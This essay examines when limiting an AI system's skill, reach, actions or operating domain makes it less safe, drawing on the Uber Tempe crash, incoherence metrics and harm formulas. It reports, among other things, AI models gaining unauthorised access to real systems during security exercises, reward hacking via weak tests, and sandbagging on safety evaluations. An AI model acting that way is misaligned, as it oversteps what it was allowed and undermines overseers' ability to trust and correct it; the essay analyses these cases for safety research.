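# When Limiting an AI System's Capability Makes It Less Safe

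## What it means to limit an AI system

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems often try to prevent harm by limiting what the systems can do. They may train a smaller model, withhold permissions, forbid certain actions or use the system only in easy conditions. This often works, but some limits remove the skill, information or action that would have prevented harm, making the system more dangerous than it would have been without them.

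In March 2018, an automated test car run by Uber hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before. Uber's engineers had designed the software to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, to guard against reacting to hazards that did not exist, and they relied on the human operator to step in. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), that the operator was looking down towards her phone.

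Limiting an AI system's capability can make it safer or less safe. The effect varies partly because people use "limiting capability" for several quite different measures, and partly because harm comes about in different ways, which the same measure affects differently.

### Four kinds of limit

A skill limit restricts how well a system performs. A developer can impose one by using a smaller model, fitting fewer sensors or removing knowledge from the model. A reach limit restricts what the system can affect, for instance by reducing its permissions or capping its spending, but does not change the quality of its judgement. An action limit is a rule that stops the system from taking a particular action, even when it judges the action necessary.

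The fourth kind restricts the operating domain, meaning the places, speeds and conditions in which a system may work. Uber's car in Tempe had a fairly narrow domain. According to the NTSB, the company let the car drive itself only on routes its staff had mapped, at no more than 45 mph, and never on highways or in heavy rain or snow. The software prevented anyone from switching on automated driving outside the mapped routes, but the operator had to keep the car out of bad weather. Uber did not restrict driving at night.

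All four kinds turn up in driving, medicine, weapons and software:

| Limit | Driving | Medicine | Weapons | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | A car with cameras and no radar | A symptom checker built on a small, cheap model | A targeting system with a single heat sensor | A coding agent without knowledge of security flaws |
| Reach | A system that controls the steering and not the brakes | An assistant that can draft a prescription and cannot send it | A drone that carries one munition | An agent with a spending cap of $50 |
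| Action | No hard braking at motorway speed | No naming of a diagnosis | No firing without a person's approval | No deleting of files |
| Operating domain | Mapped streets in dry weather | Adults with minor complaints | Open sea away from shipping lanes | A test copy of the company's code |

Different ways of limiting an AI system have quite different effects. Suppose a company has an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with software tools and little supervision) look after its customer database, and the managers grow nervous about it. If they switch to a smaller model, the agent will misread faults more often, and it can still delete every record. Read-only access would stop it from deleting anything without making it worse at reading faults, but it could no longer restore a damaged table. Requiring a person's approval to restart the server would cause little delay on a weekday afternoon,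 but at three in the morning an outage would last until someone woke up. Confining the agent to a test copy would stop it from damaging the live records, but also from looking after them.

Any of these managers could truthfully report that they had limited the agent's capability. Only the smaller model makes the agent's judgement worse, and it removes none of the agent's power to do damage.

The kinds of limit overlap. A rule in a drone's software against firing without approval is an action limit, but if the firing circuit runs through a switch in the operator's hand, it looks more like a limit on reach. Designers also combine limits, sometimes adding one to make up for another. Uber restricted its car's emergency braking because the company worried about false alarms (responses to hazards that do not exist). This restriction on action was meant to make up for perception skills the car did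 not yet have.

### Competence failures, misalignment failures and misuse

A competence failure is harm that occurs because the system lacked the skill or information to do what people wanted. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind call such failures "mistakes" and give a medical example in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Doctors and nurses often pass on important facts by word of mouth, so an AI system that can read only the digital records may decide badly. A cleverer model would not fix this by itself; someone has to give the system the missing facts, or at least let it ask for them.

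A misalignment failure is harm caused by a system competently pursuing something other than what people wanted. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that writes code and is rewarded in training whenever programmers put its changes into use. It learns to get changes accepted, which is not quite the same as writing good code. So it writes mediocre tests that its own code will pass, and takes shortcuts where human reviewers are unlikely to notice. Making such a system more skilled would not correct its aim, and would make the shortcuts harder to catch.

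Misuse is harm that a person intends and the system helps cause, as when a hacker uses a model to help attack a power grid. Real events can combine misuse with other kinds of harm. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out a copy of the model.

The distinction between an AI's competence and its aims goes back at least to *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018). Christiano calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares the AI to a human assistant who buys apples in the belief that the operator likes them, when the operator actually prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned despite the mistake, because the assistant was trying to do what the operator wanted. Better knowledge would make the assistant more competent but no more aligned.

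Christiano acknowledged that it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. A system's motive cannot be inferred directly from the objective its developers trained it on, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans do not try to maximise it. At very low levels of ability the question may not make sense, because an assistant that cannot recognise its operator can hardly be for or against the operator's wishes. In a harder, intermediate case, a system sincerely models its user's preferences but has a badly wrong theory of how people behave, so it could pursue the wrong thing very efficiently for years. Whether that is an honest error about what the user wants or a wrong aim depends on how one describes the system's workings.

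Published classifications diverge on such cases. Shah and colleagues count a lending algorithm that disproportionately rejects applicants from minority groups as misaligned, because the cause of the harm lies inside the system or its training. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, treat police forecasting software that has picked up biased associations from its data as a case of incompetence. The two examples seem alike in every way that matters, and the choice of label has practical consequences because it affects whether people decide to use a more skilful system or a more restricted one.

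### When the remedy for one harm worsens another

Jha and colleagues mainly discuss the word "alignment", which they think researchers use for conflicting aims. To show the conflict, they sort dangers by source, because they think a remedy has to fit the source. Harms from incompetence come from systems that do some task badly. Harms from misdirected competence come from systems that are highly competent at some task, including, at the extreme, future systems that pursue goals against human interests and resist human control.

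The main example of conflicting safety goals is hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods with confidence. People worried about misinformation will want to reduce it, but people worried about an AI takeover may object because the same work makes models more competent and so, without specific countermeasures, more dangerous if their aims are wrong. Situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, raises a similar difficulty. A model with more of it may make fewer mistakes, but may also be better at recognising a safety test and deliberately underperforming on it.

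Jha and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they do not measure how often it does. They leave for future research how much a given reduction in hallucination adds to the abilities a scheming model would need, and whether greater situational awareness goes along with more skill at gaming evaluations. They also concede that the conflict is not universal. They suggest that filtering a model's training data may help both people worried about takeover and people worried about social harms, while barely reducing the abilities that users care about. Filtering is itself a skill limit, so if they are right, some skill limits leave a model nearly as useful as before.

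Jha and colleagues discuss remedies that add skill, but the same reasoning applies to remedies that remove it. A developer who fears misdirected competence and responds with a weaker model will get a system that makes more errors at the tasks people still give it. How many more depends on what the developer removed. Removing knowledge of pathogens need not affect how a model schedules appointments, while halving the model's size will probably affect nearly everything it does. Even targeted removal is hard to do well. Shah and colleagues (2025) judged that removing a dangerous capability outright had proved technically elusive and might damage too many beneficial uses to be practical.

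Alignment can also conflict with preventing misuse, because a system that reliably does what its user wants will also do it for a user with bad intentions. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse for this reason, although they think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. Their claim is again only that the added risk is plausible, and it concerns future, generally intelligent systems more than present ones.

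Developers can add skill and restrictions together, and Shah and colleagues recommend both for addressing mistakes. Since mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, they see making systems more capable as a major part of the solution. Where the stakes are high, they also recommend keeping AI out of some decisions altogether, such as the use of nuclear weapons, and releasing systems in stages, from low stakes to high. They further recommend a "shield", a separate check that each action is safe before it takes effect. The operators of an AI system that cools data centres have used a shield to keep conditions within safe bounds. Of the four limits, this approach lifts the one on skill and tightens the ones on actions and operating domain.

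Shah and colleagues nonetheless leave mistakes out of the rest of their work, because they expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They make exceptions for military uses and for research that leads by accident to a destructive technology. This ranking depends heavily on their definition of severe harm, which is harm large enough to affect humanity as a whole. A car that fails to recognise a pedestrian, or a chatbot that mistakes a heart attack for indigestion, causes harm far below that threshold. But competence failures like these are a large part of what regulators of cars and clinics deal with.

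### Less safe than what

Whether a limited system is less safe can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose a health service forbids its symptom-checking chatbot to comment on chest pain. The restricted chatbot is safer than the unrestricted one if the chatbot's advice on chest pain was usually bad, and more dangerous if the advice was usually good. Both versions may be worse than an experienced nurse on the telephone. But some patients will use the chatbot at night because they have no nurse to call, and their alternative is to go back to bed without any advice.

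Regulators sometimes set the comparison in advance. UN News (2026) reported that the UN rules for automated driving of June 2026 require the automated system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. That standard is demanding and reasonable for approving a product, but it does not account for who would otherwise be driving. On a Saturday night, that may be someone who is tired or drunk, and an automated car that falls somewhat short of a competent driver could still be safer than that person.

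Whether a limit makes an AI system safer depends largely on the fallback, meaning whatever takes over when the system stops, refuses or hands over. The fallback may be a driver, a doctor, a weaker model or nothing at all. A limit doesn't remove the child from the road or relieve the patient's chest pain, so somebody or something else has to deal with the problem. A designer who adds the limit is betting that the fallback will do better in those cases. In Tempe, Uber relied on an operator to watch the road.

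For language models, the fallback is often another model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added a safeguard against using the model to develop other frontier AI systems, and such requests went to a less capable model (Fortune, 2026). At first, users could not tell when this happened. After AI researchers complained, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The visible version is safer in at least one respect. Users who do not know that a weaker model has answered will trust it as much as the stronger one, but if they are told, they can check the work more carefully or take the question elsewhere.

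Fallbacks also affect people the limit was not meant for. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, a program that screens requests for signs of misuse, it acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A programmer whose request is flagged while fixing a bug loses some of the model's help, and if the bug is a security hole, it may stay open longer.

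## Telling a competence failure from a misalignment failure

The damage an AI system does seldom reveals whether it lacked skill or had the wrong aim. Broken software from a coding agent, for instance, could come from either. Four questions help to narrow this down:

1. Would more skill or better information have removed the error?
2. Does the error repeat in the same direction when someone reruns the task?
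3. Did the system show, in its reasoning or on other tasks, that it could do better?
4. Did training reward the behaviour?

Each of these tests can mislead, and they do not always agree.

### Adding skill or information

An investigator can rerun the failed task with the missing fact or a more capable model and see whether the error goes away. Christiano's assistant, which buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, only needs to be told about the preference. If a system repeats an error when it has the relevant fact, ignorance was probably not the cause.

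What the system knew when it went wrong therefore matters. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) reproduces a checklist for diagnosing failed agents. The checklist covers whether the agent's goal matched the user's and whether the agent already had all the information it needed at that step.

Agents often fail to use information they already have. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) reports an audit of 100 failed episodes, across twelve models, in which agents had to work out what a project required. In 72 of them, the agent mishandled the evidence about those requirements. In 21, a check the agent had run printed the violation, but the agent left it uncorrected through all four submissions. In another 24, the agent collapsed, sending malformed commands or resubmitting identical work. Small open models tended to collapse before the question of what they were aiming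 at could arise. The 21 episodes with printed warnings are harder to classify, because the agent may have missed the warning through poor attention or disregarded it out of indifference.

The test has other weaknesses. A stronger model has usually been trained differently, so replacing the old model may change the system's aims as well as its skill. Information can also restrain a system with the wrong aims. For example, an agent that cheats when unobserved may stop once it learns it is being watched.

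### Rerunning the task

Language models give different answers to the same question on different occasions, so one failure may be bad luck. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this into a way of measuring failure. They run the same task many times and split the error in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance of the individual answers from their own average. The share of the error that comes from variance is what they call incoherence:

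incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 mg, and an investigator asks each of several dosing assistants for it four times.

| Assistant | Answers (mg) | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| B | 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| C | 11, 15, 11, 15 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |
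| C, upgraded | 9, 13, 9, 13 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |

A and B have the same total error, but A is always wrong in the same way and B is wrong in both directions. Assistant C averages 13 mg, so its bias is 3 and its squared bias is 9. Each of its answers is 2 mg from that average, so its variance is 4 and its incoherence is 4/13. The upgrade cuts C's error by more than half but raises its incoherence, because it removes most of the bias and none of the variance. Incoherence measures the share of the error that comes from variance and does not measure how large or frequent the errors are.

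Hägele and colleagues generally took at least 30 samples per question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all of which have since fallen well behind the frontier. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and answering questions about an AI's attitude to risks such as being disconnected. For multiple choice, they replaced squared distance with a measure of the gap between probability distributions, and two alternative formulas gave similar results. They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

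The firmest finding from Hägele and colleagues is that errors become more incoherent the longer a model reasons or the more actions it takes. Question difficulty might explain this, because harder questions take more reasoning. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment, which sorts questions by reasoning length, does not settle the paper's conclusion. But Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but substantially more incoherent, and the question's difficulty cannot explain that difference.

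Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In the optimiser experiment, larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number averaged but did not change bias. Averaging is an easy remedy on a quiz, but an agent cannot use it after taking an irreversible action, such as sending a payment.

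Hägele and colleagues conclude from these results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They admit their method needs a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended goals or hidden objectives, and they did not investigate why incoherence grows. They believe their tasks rewarded roughly what people wanted. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect that fault to dominate as models improve, because a capable model will reliably learn whatever its training rewards.

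### Consistent incompetence and erratic misalignment

Incompetence can cause bias as well as variance, so a bias-dominated failure is not necessarily a sign of misalignment, although Hägele and colleagues link the two. Assistant A could be answering 14 mg every time because it converts units wrongly, or because its training rewarded higher doses. In either case, it would give the same four answers and have an incoherence score of zero.

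RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*. He distinguishes bias caused by a lack of ability from bias caused by a propensity, and thinks the small models in the optimiser experiment plainly show the first kind. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. In replies to the post, members of Hägele's team accepted this and agreed that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. One suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. They still defended the approach, arguing that a powerful model with high variance and low bias would at least not pursue the same wrong goal from one run to the next.

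Real models can err consistently for reasons that are hard to identify. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) sorts the responses of one model, Qwen3-32B, by whether it could usually solve the question and whether it tried. The model answered a question it could not reliably solve in 20% of cases and declined one it could in only 3.4%. This clear lean towards overconfidence might come from poor calibration (a mismatch between confidence and accuracy) or from training that favoured answering, and the percentages fit both explanations.

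Misalignment can also look random. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If each of those runs is scored 1 and each harmless run 0, with 0 as the right answer, the error is 9/43, or 0.21. The squared bias is 0.04 and the variance 0.17, so the incoherence, which is the variance's share of the error, is 0.79. For any all-or-nothing error scored this way, incoherence is one minus the error rate. Rare misconduct will therefore always look like noise, even if the system pursued the same wrong aim every time.

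Even truly random errors may have little in common. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the incoherence score combines failures with different causes and fixes. Rerunning a task is still useful because it shows an operator whether a second opinion from the same system would help. A second run would often expose assistant B's errors but never assistant A's.

### Looking for signs that the system could do better

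If a system can do something but doesn't, lack of skill is a poor explanation. Its written reasoning may show that it had the ability. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which studies whether AI agents know when not to act, describes models that correctly identify a constraint and then reason their way into ignoring it. It treats these as quite different from models that never notice the constraint. It also cautions against crediting a model for a safe outcome that was due to luck, such as a payment that fails because the account is empty.

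Asking the model a separate question can also provide evidence. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) examines models that stick to a choice after a change in the situation alters its consequences. When GPT-5.4 got a case wrong, it could still predict the new consequences 94.2% of the time, almost the same rate as when it adapted, so explaining them again would hardly have helped. The small model Llama-3.1-8B acknowledged the changed situation in only 59% of its analysed failures, which looks more like a lack of ability.

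*No More, No Less* (2026) compared skill with obedience across many agents and found similar results. Its tasks contained a useful cue and a distracting instruction that the user had not asked the agents to follow. GPT-5.5 had the highest task capability but comparatively low task alignment, while Claude Opus 4.7's alignment was much closer to its capability. An agent that uses the cue and also obeys the distractor can evidently read and act on what it finds, but its failure may still be one of competence, because telling whose instructions count is also a skill.

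This kind of evidence depends heavily on who judges it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) classifies more than 3,600 agent failures and has a category for cases where a model knows its output is bad and submits it anyway. A language model assigned the labels, and the researchers reviewed random samples by hand. The labels were very consistent from run to run, but a judge can be consistently wrong, as assistant A was. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what drove its decision. And a system that shows an ability on a short, clear question may lose it hours into a long task, as people do.

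### Asking what training rewarded

The essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, on the blog Thing of Things, argues that AI systems that seem stupid are often pursuing the wrong goal. It gives the example of a military drone that shoots a child. The drone might be unable to aim or to interpret its camera feed. Or it might have learned to shoot people in hats, because every soldier in its training data wore one and no civilian did, and the child was wearing a hat. Better aim would make the drone safer in the first case but more deadly in the second.

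The hat-shooting drone looks incompetent to anyone who sees only the dead child, but it would make the same error on every rerun and shoot accurately on a firing range. The diagnosis also depends on what the drone can perceive. If its camera is too coarse to show anything about a person except headgear, the drone cannot tell a child from a soldier. A better camera is then part of the fix, and training pictures of civilians in hats would do little. If the drone sees the child clearly and fires because of the hat, those pictures would help and a better camera would change nothing.

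The essay applies the same reasoning to hallucination. Training rewards a model for guessing, since guesses are sometimes right, but not for admitting ignorance, so the model makes things up. The essay also says that internal patterns related to lying are active when models hallucinate. That would be strong evidence of misalignment, but the essay describes no experiment to support this claim.

The argument about guessing persuasively explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it lacks the answer. When a model makes a false statement about a drug's side effects, it usually both lacks the knowledge and guesses instead of abstaining. More medical knowledge would reduce how often it has to choose between guessing and abstaining, and different rewards would make it less inclined to guess when it still doesn't know. Classifying the error as only misalignment or only incompetence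 obscures one of these remedies.

A commenter on the essay asked why this view would not count every departure from ideal behaviour as misalignment, including an ordinary software bug. The objection has force because training shapes nearly everything a learned system does. Evidence that a reward encouraged an error is therefore not enough to show misalignment without some sign that the system could have done otherwise.

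Finding out what training rewarded also takes a lot of work. In July 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, proposed that independent researchers investigate serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the researchers would search the training data for similar behaviour and ideally remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, and outsiders can do it only if the developer gives them access.

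### A mixed case

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, which would be mainly a failure of information. In September it withdrew that diagnosis and conceded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now saw two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

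Its researchers reran parts of the record with edited evidence. At one decision point, stronger signs that the environment was real raised how often Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real, from about 11% of runs to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. When told explicitly that the target was live on the public internet, it no longer took the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

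Claude Opus 4.7 responded to different information. It already knew that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise included it. Further proof that the company was real made no difference, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate of any contact from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining contact was just reading. A firm instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 therefore lacked a fact about permission that it should have checked, whereas Mythos 5 mostly carried on until the facts were beyond doubt.

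The errors were also one-sided. An unreleased research model spent a long time considering whether its surroundings were real, and when the researchers replayed that part, it wrongly concluded in 75% of replays that they were simulated. In a simulated recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

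The most striking evidence concerns Mythos 5's ability to recognize a real system. The researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to be a sign of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so about only 1%. These figures are not fully comparable, because the researchers asked the copies directly, whereas the 1% counts unprompted remarks. But the gap isn't explained by Mythos 5 simply not commenting on the evidence, since it described 72% of the same evidence as part of the simulation.

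A lapse of attention might explain some of the failures to stop. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the task came last in the record, but only 40% when three more turns followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum. A system that loses track of an instruction within three turns also has a competence problem, even if it does so because of a drive to finish the task.

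The search through training found no single cause. Milder biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2 to 3% of training episodes for most of the models examined and did not become more common during training, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding it. But many training tasks do take place in simulations, and Anthropic thinks this may incline its models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. If so, that assumption worked much like the hat, as a cue that was reliable in training but failed outside it.

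Anthropic had also left some exercises out of Mythos 5's final training. These exercises rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic omitted them partly because weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake. A version trained with a broader set of such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

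Outsiders disagree about how much of this to blame on the models. One critic told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and emphasised the role of the people who had equipped the agents. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, was more troubled that agents at several companies had repeatedly chosen routes their operators had not authorised. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI also disagree over whether the newer models behaved better in AISI's scenario because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested.

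The diagnosis affects what a developer does next. If the July account is right, cutting the internet connection and clearly labelling real systems would have solved most of the problem. If the September account is right, the developer also needs to change the training, because a model that explains away ambiguous evidence will do so again wherever the labels are missing.

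## A calculation of when a limit helps and when it hurts

A developer seldom knows whether a system's next failure will come from poor skill or a wrong aim, and a limit that guards against one may cause more of the other. A simple formula puts the two on the same scale:

expected harm per task = e(1 − c)h + mM

Here e is the chance that the system makes an error, c is the share of errors that someone catches in time, and h is the harm of an uncaught error. A misdirected action is one that serves the system's own wrong aim or a malicious user. Its chance is m, and the harm it does is M. The first term covers competence failures, and the second covers misalignment failures and misuse. The numbers in the worked examples are invented.

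### The break-even point

Suppose a company can run its database agent on a full model or on a limited model from which the developer has removed most knowledge of computer security. The full agent makes an error on 0.5% of tasks. The limited agent makes an error on 3%, because ordinary database work uses some of the removed knowledge. Staff catch 60% of either agent's errors, and each uncaught error does 10 units of harm. A misdirected action does 50,000 units of harm with the full agent but only 5,000 with the limited one, which cannot break into other systems.

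- Harm from errors, full agent: 0.005 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.02 units per task
- Harm from errors, limited agent: 0.03 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.12 units per task

The limit adds 0.10 units of harm from errors to every task and takes 45,000 units off the harm of a misdirected action. It pays for itself only if m is greater than 0.10 ÷ 45,000, or about 1 in 450,000. In general, a limit that leaves m unchanged reduces total harm when

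m > (added harm from errors) ÷ (reduction in M)

If the agent handles 1,000 tasks a day, the break-even point is one misdirected action every 15 months. A manager who expects misdirected actions more often than that should choose the limited agent.

The answer depends heavily on how much harm an uncaught error does in ordinary work. If it did 1,000 units of harm, as a wrong drug dose might, the same limit would be worth having only if m exceeded 1 in 4,500. The answer also depends on whether the limit lowers M. A limit that does not, such as using a smaller model that keeps every permission, is worth having only if it makes misdirected actions rarer.

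### Limits on reach

A reach limit lowers h and M but does not change e. Suppose the company keeps the full model but lets it change only a few records at a time, which cuts h to 4 and M to 5,000.

| Agent | e | h | M | Harm from errors | Total harm if m is 1 in 1,000,000 | Total harm if m is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.5% | 10 | 50,000 | 0.020 | 0.070 | 0.520 |
| Skill limit | 3% | 10 | 5,000 | 0.120 | 0.125 | 0.170 |
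| Reach limit | 0.5% | 4 | 5,000 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.058 |

The skill limit hurts at the lower value of m and helps at the higher one. The reach limit helps at both values, and would help even if m were zero.

But the table leaves out the harm an agent prevents. Suppose the unrestricted agent would repair a damaged database table once in every 1,000 tasks, preventing 20 units of harm each time. Removing its ability to make these repairs then adds 0.02 units of harm per task. The reach limit now adds 0.008 units on balance, so it helps only if m exceeds about 1 in 5.6 million. This condition is still much easier to meet than the skill limit's.

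For limits that apply only to suspicious requests, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) proposes multiplying two ratios. The first is the total harm of misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The second is the proportion by which the restriction reduces misuse divided by the proportion by which it reduces legitimate use. Suppose there is one misuse for every 10,000 legitimate uses, and it does 2,000 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The first ratio is then 0.2. If a filter blocks 80% of misuses and 2% of legitimate uses, the second ratio is 40. The product is 8, so the harm the filter prevents is eight times the value it destroys.

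Anderljung and Hazell exclude accidents and incompetent use from their definition of misuse, and their ratios do not separately count extra mistakes by a weakened system. They do warn that capability restrictions are often blunt. The image generator DALL-E 2, for example, refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. They favour such restrictions mainly when later remedies such as policing would not be enough, when the potential harm is large, or when the restriction barely affects legitimate users.

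### The supervisor

The examples so far assume that staff catch 60% of errors whichever system they supervise. In practice, people may check a machine less carefully when it is usually right. If a system is wrong 2% of the time and its supervisors catch 80% of the errors, 0.4% of its answers are uncaught errors. If a more accurate system is wrong only 1% of the time but its supervisors catch just 30% of the errors, the figure is 0.7%. The less accurate system is safer in this case, and the more accurate one would be safer only if its supervisors caught more than 60% of its errors.

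Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* offers one explanation for why attention might fall. In its model, a recruiter can judge a candidate perfectly with some effort or follow a machine's advice. The recruiter makes the effort only when the machine leaves enough doubt to justify it. Decisions are perfect when the machine is useless, because the recruiter always checks, and when it is perfect, because its advice is never wrong. Errors occur between these extremes, even though the recruiter knows exactly how good the machine is.

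*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) instead traces the problem to workers misjudging the AI. In its model, a worker divides limited time among projects. As the AI improves, a worker who judges it correctly spends less time on each project, completes more of them and gets more done overall. A worker who overrates the AI spends too little time on each project, and over some range a larger AI lowers their joint performance. If the worker underrates the AI, performance still improves, but more slowly.

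The two explanations have different remedies. If people overrate the AI, a company can correct their beliefs and keep the better system. If they are rationally saving effort, the company has to reward vigilance, which gets more expensive as errors become rarer. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who conclude that in that case a company may rationally prefer a less reliable AI. Experimental results differ on the size of the effect. Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with a better AI were less accurate, while Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that fact-checkers did not reduce their effort enough to cancel the benefit of better advice.

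### The fallback

When a limit makes a system hand over some of its cases, the overall error rate changes by

share of cases handed over × (fallback's error rate − system's error rate on those cases)

Suppose a system hands over 10% of its cases to a fallback, which gets 8% of them wrong. If the system would have gotten 5% of those cases wrong, the handover raises the overall error rate by 0.1 × (8% − 5%), or 0.3 percentage points. If it would have gotten 20% wrong, the handover lowers the overall rate by 1.2 points. The system's average error rate isn't enough to show whether a handover helps, because the cases it hands over are usually harder than average, often for the fallback too.

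Agarwal and colleagues tested this by having people and OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether statements were true. Their best arrangement let the AI decide when it was confident and sent a statement to a person when the AI's estimate of the chance that it was true fell between 33% and 69%. This gave 74.9% correct answers, compared with about 73.3% for the AI alone and 72.3% for people who saw the AI's assessment and decided every case. They estimated that handing over cases would add almost nothing with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule that sends a fixed tenth of cases to a person could therefore help at first and become harmful as the system improves.

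### A forecast of the cost of waiting

Keeping automated cars off the road until they are nearly perfect is also a limit, with human drivers as the fallback. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), an early study of this limit from the American research institute RAND, compared releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in the long run under any of the conditions explored, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

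RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in the United States in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, reach 80% of miles driven in 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040, reach 80% of miles driven in 30 years, and save 580,000 lives by 2070.

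Much of the gap comes from the slow spread of new cars. In the second scenario, the technology is nearly perfect by 2040, only five years later than in the first, but the cars do not account for 80% of miles driven until 2070, ten years later than in the first. The early risk also falls on relatively few people, since most drivers have not yet bought one of these cars.

These results depend on assumptions that the model's user chooses, including how fast the cars spread and improve, whether people drive more because of them, whether ordinary cars also become safer, and whether owners can upgrade cars already sold. The model does not predict any of these, according to its documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association called the analysis "deeply speculative" and noted that there was no agreed way to compare the cars with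 human drivers (Medical Xpress, 2017).

Kalra and Groves found that waiting could lead to about as few deaths as early release if the cars improved quickly without wide deployment. They thought such improvement was implausible, but it looks less so now. Waymo improved its cars in a company-run fleet without selling them to the public, and its own analysis shows far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. But that fleet learned on public roads, so its record supports gradual release more than waiting.

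Kalra herself thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. RAND disclosed that her husband was co-founder and president of a self-driving company, and said he had no influence on the work.

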